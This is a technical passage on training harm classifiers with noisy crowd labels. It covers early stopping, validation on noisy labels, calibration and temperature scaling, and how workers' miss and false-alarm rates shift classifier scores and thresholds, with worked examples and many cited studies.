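Among 1,000 items, 500 are harmful, and 150 of those are labelled "benign". Model A flags all 500 harmful items, so it disagrees with those 150 labels. It also flags 50 benign items, bringing its disagreements to 200, or 20%. Model B flags 400 harmful items, of which 120 are labelled benign, and misses 100, of which 70 are labelled harmful, so it has 190 disagreements, or 19%. Checking against these noisy labels therefore favors model B, even though it makes twice as many real mistakes as model A and misses a fifth of the harmful items.

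The reason becomes clear when the noisy error is split into its parts. If *h* is the share of items that are harmful, and the labelling errors are otherwise random, then

$$\text{noisy error} = hm + (1-h)f + h(1-2m)\times\text{harm missed} + (1-h)(1-2f)\times\text{benign flagged}$$

The first two terms are the same for every model. In the last two, a missed harmful item counts as 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of an error, while a flagged benign item counts as a full error, so one false alarm adds as much to the error measured by the check as two and a half misses. If workers miss 60% of the harm, as with the coded threats, the weight of a miss falls to −0.2, and missing more harmful items lowers a model's noisy error.

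A perfect model would have a noisy error of 15% in this example and would beat both A and B. With *m* and *f* below 50%, the order of two models can reverse only if one misses less harm and the other raises fewer false alarms. Two epochs of the same training run might not differ in this way. If later training makes a network worse on both harmful and benign items, its error on the noisy check will rise.

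### How noisy validation performs in practice

Toner and Storkey expected from their theory that noisy validation would work badly outside the symmetric case. They had also seen it fail for decision trees. On a dataset where 42% of labels were wrong and all the mislabeled items in each class had the same wrong label, choosing a tree's depth by its noisy accuracy produced a tree 18% less accurate than the best one. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

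They then tested ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions each. Networks trained for up to 100 or 150 epochs, with a patience of ten where early stopping was used. Stopping on noisy labels did about as well as stopping on clean ones in 93% of the 60 combinations, and it beat training to the end in 75%. The gains were sometimes large. For handwritten digits with symmetric noise and the usual log loss, accuracy on clean test data was 88% with early stopping and 34% without it.

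The 93% is somewhat inflated, because it includes every case where the two results' margins of uncertainty overlapped. In one experiment with handwritten characters, noisy stopping averaged 54% and clean stopping 75%, but the margins overlapped because noisy stopping's results varied so much over its three runs.

On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end beat both noisy and clean stopping with all six loss functions, and in one case it beat noisy stopping by ten percentage points. Since clean stopping also did worse, noise in the validation labels can't be the main reason. The more likely reason is the patience of ten, which ended training before the network reached its best epoch. Toner and Storkey warn that when only about 5% of labels are wrong, test accuracy can peak, fall, and later rise to a second, higher peak, which a rule with low patience would miss.

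In all these tests, the correct label remained the most common one for every kind of image. When Toner and Storkey added enough noise that this was no longer true, noisy stopping immediately fell behind clean stopping. They can't fully explain why noisy stopping works so well at lower noise levels, and say their theory is incomplete.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) presents Label Wave, a method for choosing when to stop training without a validation set. Label Wave counts how many training items the network classifies differently from one epoch to the next. This count falls at first as the predictions settle, then rises when the network starts to fit many wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled items. Label Wave smooths the count by averaging it over several epochs and selects the model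 at the first minimum.

With 40% random label errors on CIFAR-10, Label Wave reached an accuracy of 81.6%. Ordinary early stopping reached 80.3% when it set aside 5% of the data for validation and 77.4% when it set aside 30%. Part of Label Wave's advantage comes from training on all the data. In tests with many networks and kinds of noise, including one text dataset, it chose a model whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best epoch's.

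Accuracy can be poor even at the best epoch. Yuan and colleagues found that when 80% of labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image, accuracy was only 20.6% at the best epoch and 20.1% at the one Label Wave chose. Label Wave also saves held-out data, but this matters less for a harm classifier, whose developer needs held-out items anyway to check calibration and set a threshold.

### Large networks that gain nothing

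Some networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs. Their training set contained 2,800 pictures of each, plus 1,400 pictures of cars that they had labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. A network can fit the labels of the cars only by memorising them. As expected, the test error of small and shallow networks eventually rose as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every car, and their error hardly rose with further training.

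The cars looked nothing like the test pictures, so a network might store their labels without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs, and the large networks behaved much the same way. The result also held with the log loss and other common training methods.

They can explain such behaviour mathematically only for a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between a new item and each training item. One part of this measure picks up the rule that the items share. Another part lets the model adjust its output for a single training item with little effect elsewhere. If the individual part is strong enough, the model can store the random labels there without spoiling the shared rule. If the shared part is too strong, fitting the random labels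 distorts the rule and early stopping helps. This happens when

$$\frac{\text{strength of the shared part}}{\text{strength of the individual part}} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

where *ε* is the share of random labels. The right-hand side is 1.03 when 10% of labels are random and 0.55 when 40% are, so early stopping helps more of these models as the labels get worse. Nobody has shown that deep networks arrive at a similar balance, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave the question open.

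### Text classifiers and the kind of error

For text, early stopping can still make a large difference. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on four datasets. For English news stories and film reviews, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. For headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, they used weak supervision, in which simple rules assign labels automatically. One rule used a list of African countries and their capitals to find headlines for the topic "Africa". They used accuracy on equally noisy validation data to decide when to stop training, and tested on clean labels.

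| Dataset | Wrong labels | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | none | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| English news | 40%, random | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| English news | 70%, random | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| Film reviews | 20%, random | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| Film reviews | 40%, random | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33%, from rules | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa headlines | 50%, from rules | 47.0% | 47.0% |

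When the label errors were random, early stopping preserved most of the accuracy. Even at 20% noise, it raised accuracy on film reviews by almost six percentage points, so the result for large image networks doesn't carry over to BERT. But the experiments differ in many ways. Assigning random labels to a fifth of the cat and dog images makes only about a tenth of the labels wrong, and BERT had already learned from a great deal of other text. BERT is also far smaller than today's guard models. It has 110 million weights, while Llama Guard 3 8B has about 8 billion.

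Early stopping barely improved accuracy when the label errors came from rules. On the Hausa headlines, the noisy labels gave 47% accuracy with or without it, while correct labels would have given about 84%. Choosing the epoch with clean labels changed accuracy by only one to two percentage points on the Hausa and Yorùbá data, so the noisy validation set wasn't the main problem. The network had already learned the errors by its best epoch.

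The training losses suggest why. When training stopped, the randomly mislabelled news stories had much higher losses than the correctly labelled ones, so BERT had not yet fitted them. For the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, the losses overlapped far more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that errors which depend on the text are easier for BERT to fit. If a rule labels every headline containing a certain word as "Africa", the errors share a pattern that a network can learn as quickly as the real topic. The Hausa data were especially hard because most of the headlines labelled "Nigeria" were mislabelled. The small Hausa training set, with only 2,045 headlines, may have made things worse.

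Crowd errors fall between random mistakes and mistakes that follow fixed rules. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) imitated them by swapping in labels that real annotators had given when several people labelled the same item. They again used BERT with early stopping on noisy validation data. On TweetNLP, which tests identifying the part of speech of words in tweets, accuracy fell from 91.0% with clean labels to 82.1% with 10% noise and 73.0% with 30%. On SNLI, which tests judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 85.0% to 82.0% with 30% noise.

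Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many SNLI items were already ambiguous, so the "wrong" label was often defensible. SNLI also has about 30 times as many training examples, which could reduce the effect of the noise. Agro and Aldarmaki tried several remedies besides early stopping, such as removing high-loss items and combining several models, but none helped consistently on all the datasets. They used early stopping for all their models, so the study can't show how much worse the results would have been without it.

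### Errors that people share

The cleanest comparison of human and random errors uses images. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each photograph, and named the result CIFAR-10N. Single workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. A deliberately bad set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, has 40% errors.

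For each set, Wei and colleagues also made an artificial copy with the same rate of confusion between every pair of classes. If workers called 10% of deer "horse", for instance, the copy would give that label to a random 10% of deer. Ordinary training gave lower test accuracy with the human errors every time, by 4.4 percentage points for the majority labels and 9.0 for the worst ones. The difference was only 1.2 points on a similar dataset with 100 classes, and some special training methods for noisy labels did equally well on both kinds of error. The networks also became confident in wrong answers more readily when the errors were human, which Wei and colleagues attributed to workers making mistakes on ambiguous and misleading pictures.

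Some apparent memorisation here is ordinary learning. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) trained 1,500 networks on one of the CIFAR-10N sets, each time leaving out a different random selection of photographs, so that they could compare networks that had seen a particular wrong label with networks that hadn't. If only the first group predicts the wrong label, those networks have memorised it, but if both groups do, they must have learned it from other photographs.

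The second outcome was more common for human errors than for artificial ones. Many of these photographs formed tight groups of similar pictures with the same wrong label, such as deer that workers had called horses. A network learns such a group early, as it does any other shared pattern, and the mistake would count as correct on a validation set labelled by the same workers.

Harmless posts in African American English could form a similar group in a harm dataset. If most raters flag them as offensive, a classifier will learn to flag new posts in the dialect, whichever epoch the developer keeps.

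## What early stopping does to the confidence scores

After a network has fitted its training labels, it can still lower its training log loss by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1. This changes none of its decisions, so its accuracy stays the same. The strongest argument for using early stopping to protect the scores is that it ends training before they have moved far.

### Why the scores become extreme

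A harmful training text with a logit of 2 (the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" one) has a score of 0.88 and a log loss of 0.127. If further training triples the weights in the network's last layer, every logit triples, and the text then has a logit of 6, a score of 0.998 and a loss of 0.002. Every other training item that the network already classifies according to its label also gets a more extreme score and a lower loss. The loss never reaches zero, so once the network has fitted all the labels, gradient descent keeps enlarging the logits for as long as training lasts.

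New texts are different, because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose it is right about nine in ten. If all the logits have a size of 2, the average loss is 0.33. If they have a size of 6, the loss is 0.60, although the error rate is still 10%. The loss is lowest at a logit size of about 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9, the same as the network's accuracy.

When logits grow, a safeguard with a fixed threshold can start to block texts it used to allow. For example, if all logits triple, the ranking of texts stays the same, but a text that scored 0.70 now scores 0.93 and is blocked at a threshold of 0.9.

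Memorising wrong labels makes this worse. In the earlier example of 100 similar threats, the scores settled at 0.8, the share that workers had labelled harmful. A new threat also scores 0.8 if the developer stops training at the balance point. With further training, the network learns the details that set the 20 mislabelled texts apart, so those texts no longer keep the logit for the shared wording low, and it rises. A new threat contains none of those details, so it may then score 0.99, even though workers would label only 80% of such texts harmful.

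In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured the growing overconfidence. They trained an image network on photographs, 40% of them wrongly labelled, and found the best temperature after each epoch. That temperature rose as training went on, so the scores needed more and more correction.

### A proof that stopping early calibrates

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that a well-chosen stopping time gives calibrated scores in a simple setting. Their classifier is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a score. They assume that the labels come from a model of the same form, with true weights *w\**:

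$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot w^*}}$$

Labels are therefore partly random, and no classifier can predict all of them. The data have at least as many features as training examples, so some set of weights fits every training label, including the unlucky ones. Wu and colleagues define the calibration error of weights *w* as

$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\text{score}_w(x) - \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid x)\big)^2\right]$$

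*C* is stricter than the ECE. A constant score of 0.5 can have an ECE of zero, but its *C* is zero only if every item has a 50% chance of being harmful.

The proof uses the log loss to bound the calibration error *C*. At the right stopping time, the classifier's expected log loss on new items approaches that of the true weights as the training set grows. *C* is at most half the difference between these two losses. If the difference is 0.02, then *C* is at most 0.01, so the typical gap between score and true probability is at most 0.1.

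Without early stopping, the weights grow in size without limit while their direction settles. Scores approach 0 or 1 even for items whose true probability lies in between. The expected loss on new items becomes infinite, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant however much data is added, as long as features still outnumber examples.

Early stopping works here because it keeps the weights small, much as a penalty on large weights would. At every step, the weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees from those a matching penalty would produce, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. The guarantees for early stopping also hold for such a penalty.

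Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, reached a conclusion for networks with one hidden layer similar to the one for linear classifiers. They make no assumption about how the probability of a label depends on the input. With enough data, units and training steps, the scores come as close as desired to the true probabilities. The number of units needed grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the acceptable excess loss, if the developer somehow knows how far the weights should move, and as 1/ε^(40/3) otherwise. For an excess of 0.1, leaving out constants, that is 100 million units or more than 20 trillion. They do not prove that networks need early stopping. Their only result against fitting every label covers classifiers with a single number as input.

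### The limits of the proof

Wu and colleagues stop training when the training loss has fallen to that of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them. Nobody can apply this rule directly, because the true weights are unknown. They describe the theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, which in practice people have to tune on a validation set. The calibration guarantee also depends on labels following the logistic model. If they don't, the bound on the log loss can still hold, but it no longer implies anything about calibration.

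The more serious limit for a harm classifier is that both proofs concern the probability of the sampled labels. With crowd labels, this is the observed-label probability, the chance that a worker would label the text harmful. It can differ from the true-label probability, the chance that the text breaks the policy. For the dry chemistry text that one worker in ten flags, ideal early stopping would produce a score of 0.1, whether or not the text breaks the policy.

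### Calibration over a real training run

Real networks often show the pattern the theory predicts. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image networks and the language model Llama 3 8B through training. In all three, validation ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

Stopping too early can harm calibration just as much. Xie and colleagues looked at epochs 40, 60 and 200 of a 50-layer image network. The expected calibration error (ECE) was highest at epoch 40, when the network hadn't yet learned to separate the classes, and lowest at epoch 60. Accuracy was highest at epoch 200.

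After full fine-tuning on a set of difficult school science questions, Llama 3 8B answered 81.3% correctly, with an ECE of 17.2%. Xie and colleagues also trained it using an early version of the model as a reference, adding a penalty when later versions departed from its predictions or from the way it grouped the items. The ECE fell to 3.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. With a late version as the reference, the ECE was 9.7%, so the early model contained information about uncertainty that the later one had lost. But their main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the calibration error with far less effort.

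### Two kinds of error in one loss

If temperature scaling can repair overconfidence after training, perhaps the stopping rule shouldn't try to prevent it. Berta and colleagues develop this argument by splitting a classifier's expected loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}, \qquad \text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{loss}\big(g(\text{score})\big)$$

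Here *g* can be any function that turns old scores into new ones. The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, and it measures how well the scores separate the classes. The calibration error is the part that recalibration removes. (It is measured in units of loss, so it isn't the same number as the ECE.)

Classifiers A and B from the table of ten items, with log losses of 0.70 and 0.48, illustrate the split between refinement and calibration error. B is A after temperature scaling, so if that is the only recalibration allowed, both have a refinement error of about 0.48. A also has a calibration error of 0.22, and B has almost none. Allowing any recalibration function would be useless with so few items, because the ten scores are all different and a function could map each one to its label, for a loss of zero. Berta and colleagues therefore estimate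 the refinement error as the validation loss after temperature scaling, which fits only one number.

In an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs. The total loss was lowest between those epochs, when neither error was at its minimum. The experiment left out weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to make the effect easier to see, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training.

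Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. Berta and colleagues calculated both errors for logistic regression on two overlapping clouds of points, varying a penalty on large weights instead of the number of epochs. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first, as in their image experiments. If a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error does, and a developer who waits for the lowest loss trains for too long. It isn't clear which case applies to harm classifiers. In this simplified model, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating lowered the loss by up to 25%, but by only 2% in one typical example.

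### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

In practice, the developer fits a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and records the loss after scaling. The developer then keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss and uses that epoch's temperature to compute the final scores. Fitting a temperature takes little time compared with an epoch of training.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on two image networks and three datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. They held back 10% of the training images for validation and applied temperature scaling to the final model whichever rule had chosen it. These are the averages for the smaller network:

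| Dataset | Measure used for stopping | Log loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 0.155 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | log loss | 0.161 | 94.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | log loss after scaling | 0.154 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 1.001 | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | log loss | 1.015 | 73.2% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | log loss after scaling | 0.983 | 73.0% | 1.6% |
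| House numbers | accuracy | 0.124 | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| House numbers | log loss | 0.120 | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| House numbers | log loss after scaling | 0.119 | 97.0% | 0.6% |

The new rule has the lowest log loss on each dataset, but the differences are small. The ECE hardly depends on the rule. Once the developer recalibrates, calibration depends mostly on the temperature, and the choice of epoch mainly affects how well the scores separate the classes.

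The second test used 196 datasets in table form, each with between 1,000 and 100,000 rows. Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For each dataset they made five random splits into training, validation and test data and tried 30 settings per method. They used the validation set to choose both the epoch and the settings.

On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, choosing the stopping point by the validation loss after temperature scaling usually gave a lower test loss than choosing it by the ordinary validation loss. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss, even after temperature scaling. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show which method was better. The advantage of using the loss after scaling became visible at roughly 10,000 rows, which left 1,600 for validation. Many teams have fewer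 trusted labels than that, though they may have plenty of crowd labels.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) builds the same division into training. In the first stage, the main body of the network learns to place items of the same class close together and items of different classes further apart. In the second, the developer freezes that part and trains only a final linear layer, with an added penalty for miscalibration.

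### What each stopping rule protects

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. Suppose models C and D are both right about 90% of the time. C gives higher confidence to the easy half of the items, where it is right about 99% of the time, than to the hard half, where it is right about 81% of the time. D gives every item the same confidence. After perfect recalibration, C has a log loss of 0.27 and D has one of 0.33. An operator who wants to block only when the classifier is at least 95% sure can use C for the easy half of the items, but D never reaches that level. A stopping rule based on accuracy treats the two models as equal, and temperature scaling can't make D separate easy items from hard ones.

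| Measure used for stopping | Epoch it tends to choose | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | late | decisions at 0.5 | can pick a model whose scores separate the classes poorly at other thresholds |
| Log loss | early | the scores as the model produces them | can stop before the model separates the classes as well as it could |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | later than log loss | separation of the classes across the whole range of scores | raw scores may be extreme, and a small validation set can mislead |

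The typical epochs come from Berta and colleagues' experiments on tabular data. The third rule makes sense only if the developer applies the temperature. A developer who chooses an epoch this way but deploys the raw scores may get a more overconfident classifier than ordinary early stopping would have given. Log loss is the safer measure for a team that will use raw scores.

The choice of measure matters most when labels contain errors. Ranjan and colleagues compared stopping rules on CIFAR-10N, the version of CIFAR-10 that crowd workers relabelled, training for 100 epochs and repeating each experiment eight times:

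| Labels | Share wrong | Epoch with lowest validation loss | Epoch with lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0% | 90 | 92 |
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 10 | 94 |
| One worker | 17% | 8 | 22 |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 8 | 10 |

With the original labels, both rules lead to almost the same epoch. With majority labels, only 9% of which are wrong, they are 84 epochs apart. The network goes on learning from correctly labelled photographs, so its error still falls, but it has also become confident about labels it memorised, and this raises its loss. With more wrong labels, memorisation harms the error early as well, and the rules come closer together again. (The 22 for a single worker's labels is an average over runs that differed widely.)

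### When recalibration changes which epoch is best

Ranjan and colleagues call it "post-hoc reversal" when one model is worse than another before such corrections but better after them. Besides temperature scaling, they averaged the weights from all epochs up to the chosen one and combined the eight training runs into one classifier. With the majority labels, choosing by the loss after all these steps moved the chosen epoch from about 10 to 53. The final loss was 0.543, compared with 0.608 when they chose the epoch first and corrected afterwards. With the worst labels, choosing by the error after the same steps moved the chosen epoch from about 10 to 24 and lowered the final error from 44.3% to 42.9%.

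The lower error probably comes from the averaging, since temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5 and so can't change the error. From one epoch to the next, the network changed its prediction about twice as often for mislabelled training photographs as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging many versions of the network cancels much of what it has only just memorised and keeps what the versions share.

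The same approach helped BERT predict star ratings from 25,000 Yelp reviews. Reviewers have different standards for giving four stars or five, much as crowd workers disagree about where offence becomes hatred. When Ranjan and colleagues chose the epoch using results measured after averaging and scaling instead of before, the loss fell from 0.890 to 0.854 and the error from 38.0% to 37.3%.

The validation and test labels in these experiments were deliberately as noisy as the training labels, because clean labels are often unavailable. A lower loss therefore means a better prediction of what the labellers would say. If the labellers share a mistake, training for more epochs and fitting the temperature well can lead the classifier to reproduce that mistake, with a probability closer to how often the labellers make it.

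### Fine-tuned language models

Most of these experiments trained image networks, not guard models, but fine-tuning can also harm the calibration of language models. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that several open models became much worse calibrated when trained to follow instructions. They examine label smoothing as a remedy, which replaces a label of 1 with a value such as 0.95. The loss is then lowest at a logit of about 2.9, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. Huang and colleagues also found that smoothing helps much less in some settings, which they attribute to the size of the model's internal layers and vocabulary.

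A single epoch of fine-tuning can make a large difference to the quality of a model's confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and measured this quality after each one. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is high when the wrong answers are the ones with the lowest confidence, and the largest drop from one epoch to the next was 0.290. The ratio is closer to a measure of refinement than of calibration, so temperature scaling would not repair such a drop. The paper recommends that developers tune the patience of their stopping rule with confidence scores in mind.

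Fine-tuning can also improve calibration if the model starts out overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the language model Qwen3 to label prompts "Safe" or "Unsafe", using 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Before fine-tuning, the largest model had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 17.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the log loss raised the accuracy to 88.1% and cut the ECE to 3.9%. The ECE was 6.8% on XSTest, a set of prompts the model had not trained on.

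They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 88.8%, but the ECE was 10.7%. The reward for a correct verdict is the same whether the confidence is 0.6 or 0.99, so it doesn't directly train the model to express its uncertainty accurately.

Early stopping is unlikely to solve this problem, because the scores are extreme before training begins. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the untrained models, between 95% and almost 100% of the verdicts on moderation prompts had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite verdict, taken from a different prompt. The verdict flipped in at least 92% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. The score therefore reflects how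 clearly the written reasoning points to a verdict, and is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is right. A penalty that pushed the scores of wrong verdicts towards 0.5 during training reduced the ECE to 7.1%, still well above the ECE after ordinary fine-tuning.

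## How label errors shift scores without any memorisation

Early stopping and temperature scaling can bring a classifier's scores close to the probability that crowd workers would label an item harmful, but operators usually want the probability that the item is harmful. If workers make mistakes, these two probabilities usually differ, even when the classifier hasn't memorised any labels.

### From true to observed probability

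Take a text that is truly harmful with probability *p*. Workers can end up labelling it harmful in two ways. Either it is harmful and they notice, which has probability (1 − *m*)*p*, or it is benign and they raise a false alarm, which has probability *f*(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

$$\text{observed-label probability} = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-m-f)\,p$$

If several workers vote on each text, *m* and *f* are the error rates of the final label. Their sum has to be below 1. At exactly 1, harmful and benign texts would receive the label "harmful" equally often, so the labels would contain no information about harm.

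Suppose workers miss 20% of harmful texts and raise false alarms on 2% of benign ones. The observed-label probability is then 0.02 + 0.78*p*.

| True probability of harm | Share of workers' labels that are "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.722 |
| 0.80 | 0.644 |
| 0.615 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.00 | 0.02 |

### Why training settles on the observed probability

Imagine a very large number of texts with the same content and a true probability of 0.9. Workers label 72.2% of them harmful. If the classifier gives them all the score *s*, its average log loss (also called cross-entropy) is

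$$-0.722 \ln s - 0.278 \ln(1-s)$$

The loss is lowest at *s* = 0.722, where it equals 0.591. At the correct score of 0.9 the loss would be 0.716, so training moves the classifier away from that score. The classifier hasn't memorised anything, since every text in the group gets the same score whatever its own label.

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* that, with unlimited data, a model trained in the ordinary way on noisy labels learns to predict the probability of the observed label, and its ECE against true labels stays above zero. If training accounts for the error rates, the model learns the probability of the true label. To approximate the unlimited-data case, they trained only a linear classifier on top of a pretrained image network, which leaves less room for memorisation. Accounting for the error rates steadily improved calibration,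 while the gain in accuracy was clearest where many labels were wrong.

### The same ranking with different thresholds

An operator who blocks at 0.5 will hardly notice the shift. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.615, so the operator wrongly allows only texts with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.615, which are slightly more likely to be harmful than not. But an operator who blocks only scores above 0.8 will block nothing, because even a certainly harmful text scores 0.80. That operator would need a threshold of 0.644 to block texts that are at least 80% likely to be harmful.

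If both error rates equal *r*, decisions at 0.5 don't change at all. The appendix of *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows this in one line:

$$\text{observed} - 0.5 = (1-2r)(\text{true} - 0.5)$$

The two sides have the same sign as long as *r* is below 0.5. Toner and Storkey prove a broader version for any number of classes. If the noise doesn't change which label is most likely, the best possible decisions against noisy labels are also the best against true labels. The theorem is about which class is most likely and doesn't limit how far the scores move.

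Constant error rates also leave the ranking of texts unchanged, because the formula turns a higher true probability into a higher observed one. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that a good scoring function can be learned directly from noisy labels and that the only difficulty is finding the threshold. A classifier trained on noisy labels in this way offers the same trade-offs between recall and false-positive rate as one trained on true labels, but at different thresholds.

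### What it means to ignore wrong labels

A cluster of harmful texts with 20% wrong labels should score 0.8, though research on early stopping can seem to contradict this. Li and colleagues proved that early-stopped networks recover the true labels of clustered data, and they describe their network as "essentially ignoring the noisy labels". A network that really ignored them would give the cluster a score of 1.

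The explanation is that they code the two classes as −1 and 1 and take whichever number is closer to the network's output as its answer. In a cluster where 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are −1, the average label is 0.6. An output of 0.6 is closer to 1, so it counts as correct. It corresponds to a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues also study the special case where all inputs in a cluster are identical. There they prove that each output ends up within 4*ρ* of the true label, where *ρ* is the largest share of wrong labels in any cluster. For *ρ* = 0.2 this allows anything above 0.2, or a score above 0.6. Their proof implies that the output in fact approaches the cluster's average label. A network can't give identical inputs different outputs, so it can't memorise wrong labels here however long it trains, and early stopping is unnecessary. The scores are shifted all the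 same. (Their proof uses squared error instead of log loss, but the average label minimises both.)

*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) describes a method that gives every training item its own adjustable number, which can absorb a wrong label. The developer discards these numbers after training. With 60% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-10, the method reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for early stopping. The paper's guarantee for two classes has a similar limit, since it covers only the sign of the output. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability *r*. If the labels are +1 and −1, these errors shrink the average label for a certainly positive item from 1 to 1 − 2*r*. The sign doesn't change as long as *r* is below 0.5, but at *r* = 0.2 an item that should score 1 on a 0-to-1 scale scores 0.8.

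### When harm is rare

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful, and that each worker correctly labels 80% of harmful messages and 98% of benign ones. Among a million messages, workers would label as harmful 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 19,980 of the 999,000 benign ones. About 96% of the 20,780 "harmful" labels would therefore be wrong.

The same formula applies when harmful messages are rare, but nearly all messages are then at the low end, where false alarms dominate. The average score is 0.021, about 21 times the actual share of harmful messages. A message with a 1% chance of being harmful scores 0.028 and one with a 0.1% chance scores 0.021, so a tenfold difference in risk changes the score by only 0.007. With these error rates, scores below 0.091 are too high and scores above it are too low.

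A majority vote among three independent workers lowers the miss rate to 10.4% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.12%, but 57% of the "harmful" labels are still wrong. Developers can instead collect training data in which harm is common, as the BeaverTails team did, but the scores then need a further adjustment for ordinary traffic, as do scores based on Perspective API's half-toxic reference set.

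### One threshold, two standards

Real error rates vary with the text. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula still holds if each text's own *m* and *f* replace the constants. But the same score can then mean different things for different texts.

In the earlier example, workers miss 5% of threats in plain language and 60% of coded ones. We now assume that they also mislabel 2% of harmless messages as threats, whether the language is plain or coded.

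| True probability of a threat | Score, plain language | Score, coded language |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the safeguard blocks plain messages that are at least 35% likely to be threats, but blocks coded ones only if they are at least 87% likely to be. At 0.5 it blocks no coded threats. The ranking is also wrong, because a plain message that is 50% likely to be a threat scores higher than a coded message that is certain to be one. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this. Coded messages that are certain to be threats and plain messages that are 41% likely to be threats both score 0.40, so any function of the score alone gives them the same value.

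False alarms can cause the same problem in the other direction. For example, workers might miss 20% of harmful posts everywhere, but wrongly flag 20% of harmless posts in one dialect and 2% of other harmless posts. A threshold of 0.3 would then correspond to a true probability of harm of 0.17 for posts in the dialect and 0.36 for the rest.

Menon and colleagues also consider noise that varies between texts but makes both kinds of error equally likely for any one text. If that shared error rate is *r*, a true probability above *t* corresponds to an observed probability above

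$$t + r\,(1-2t)$$

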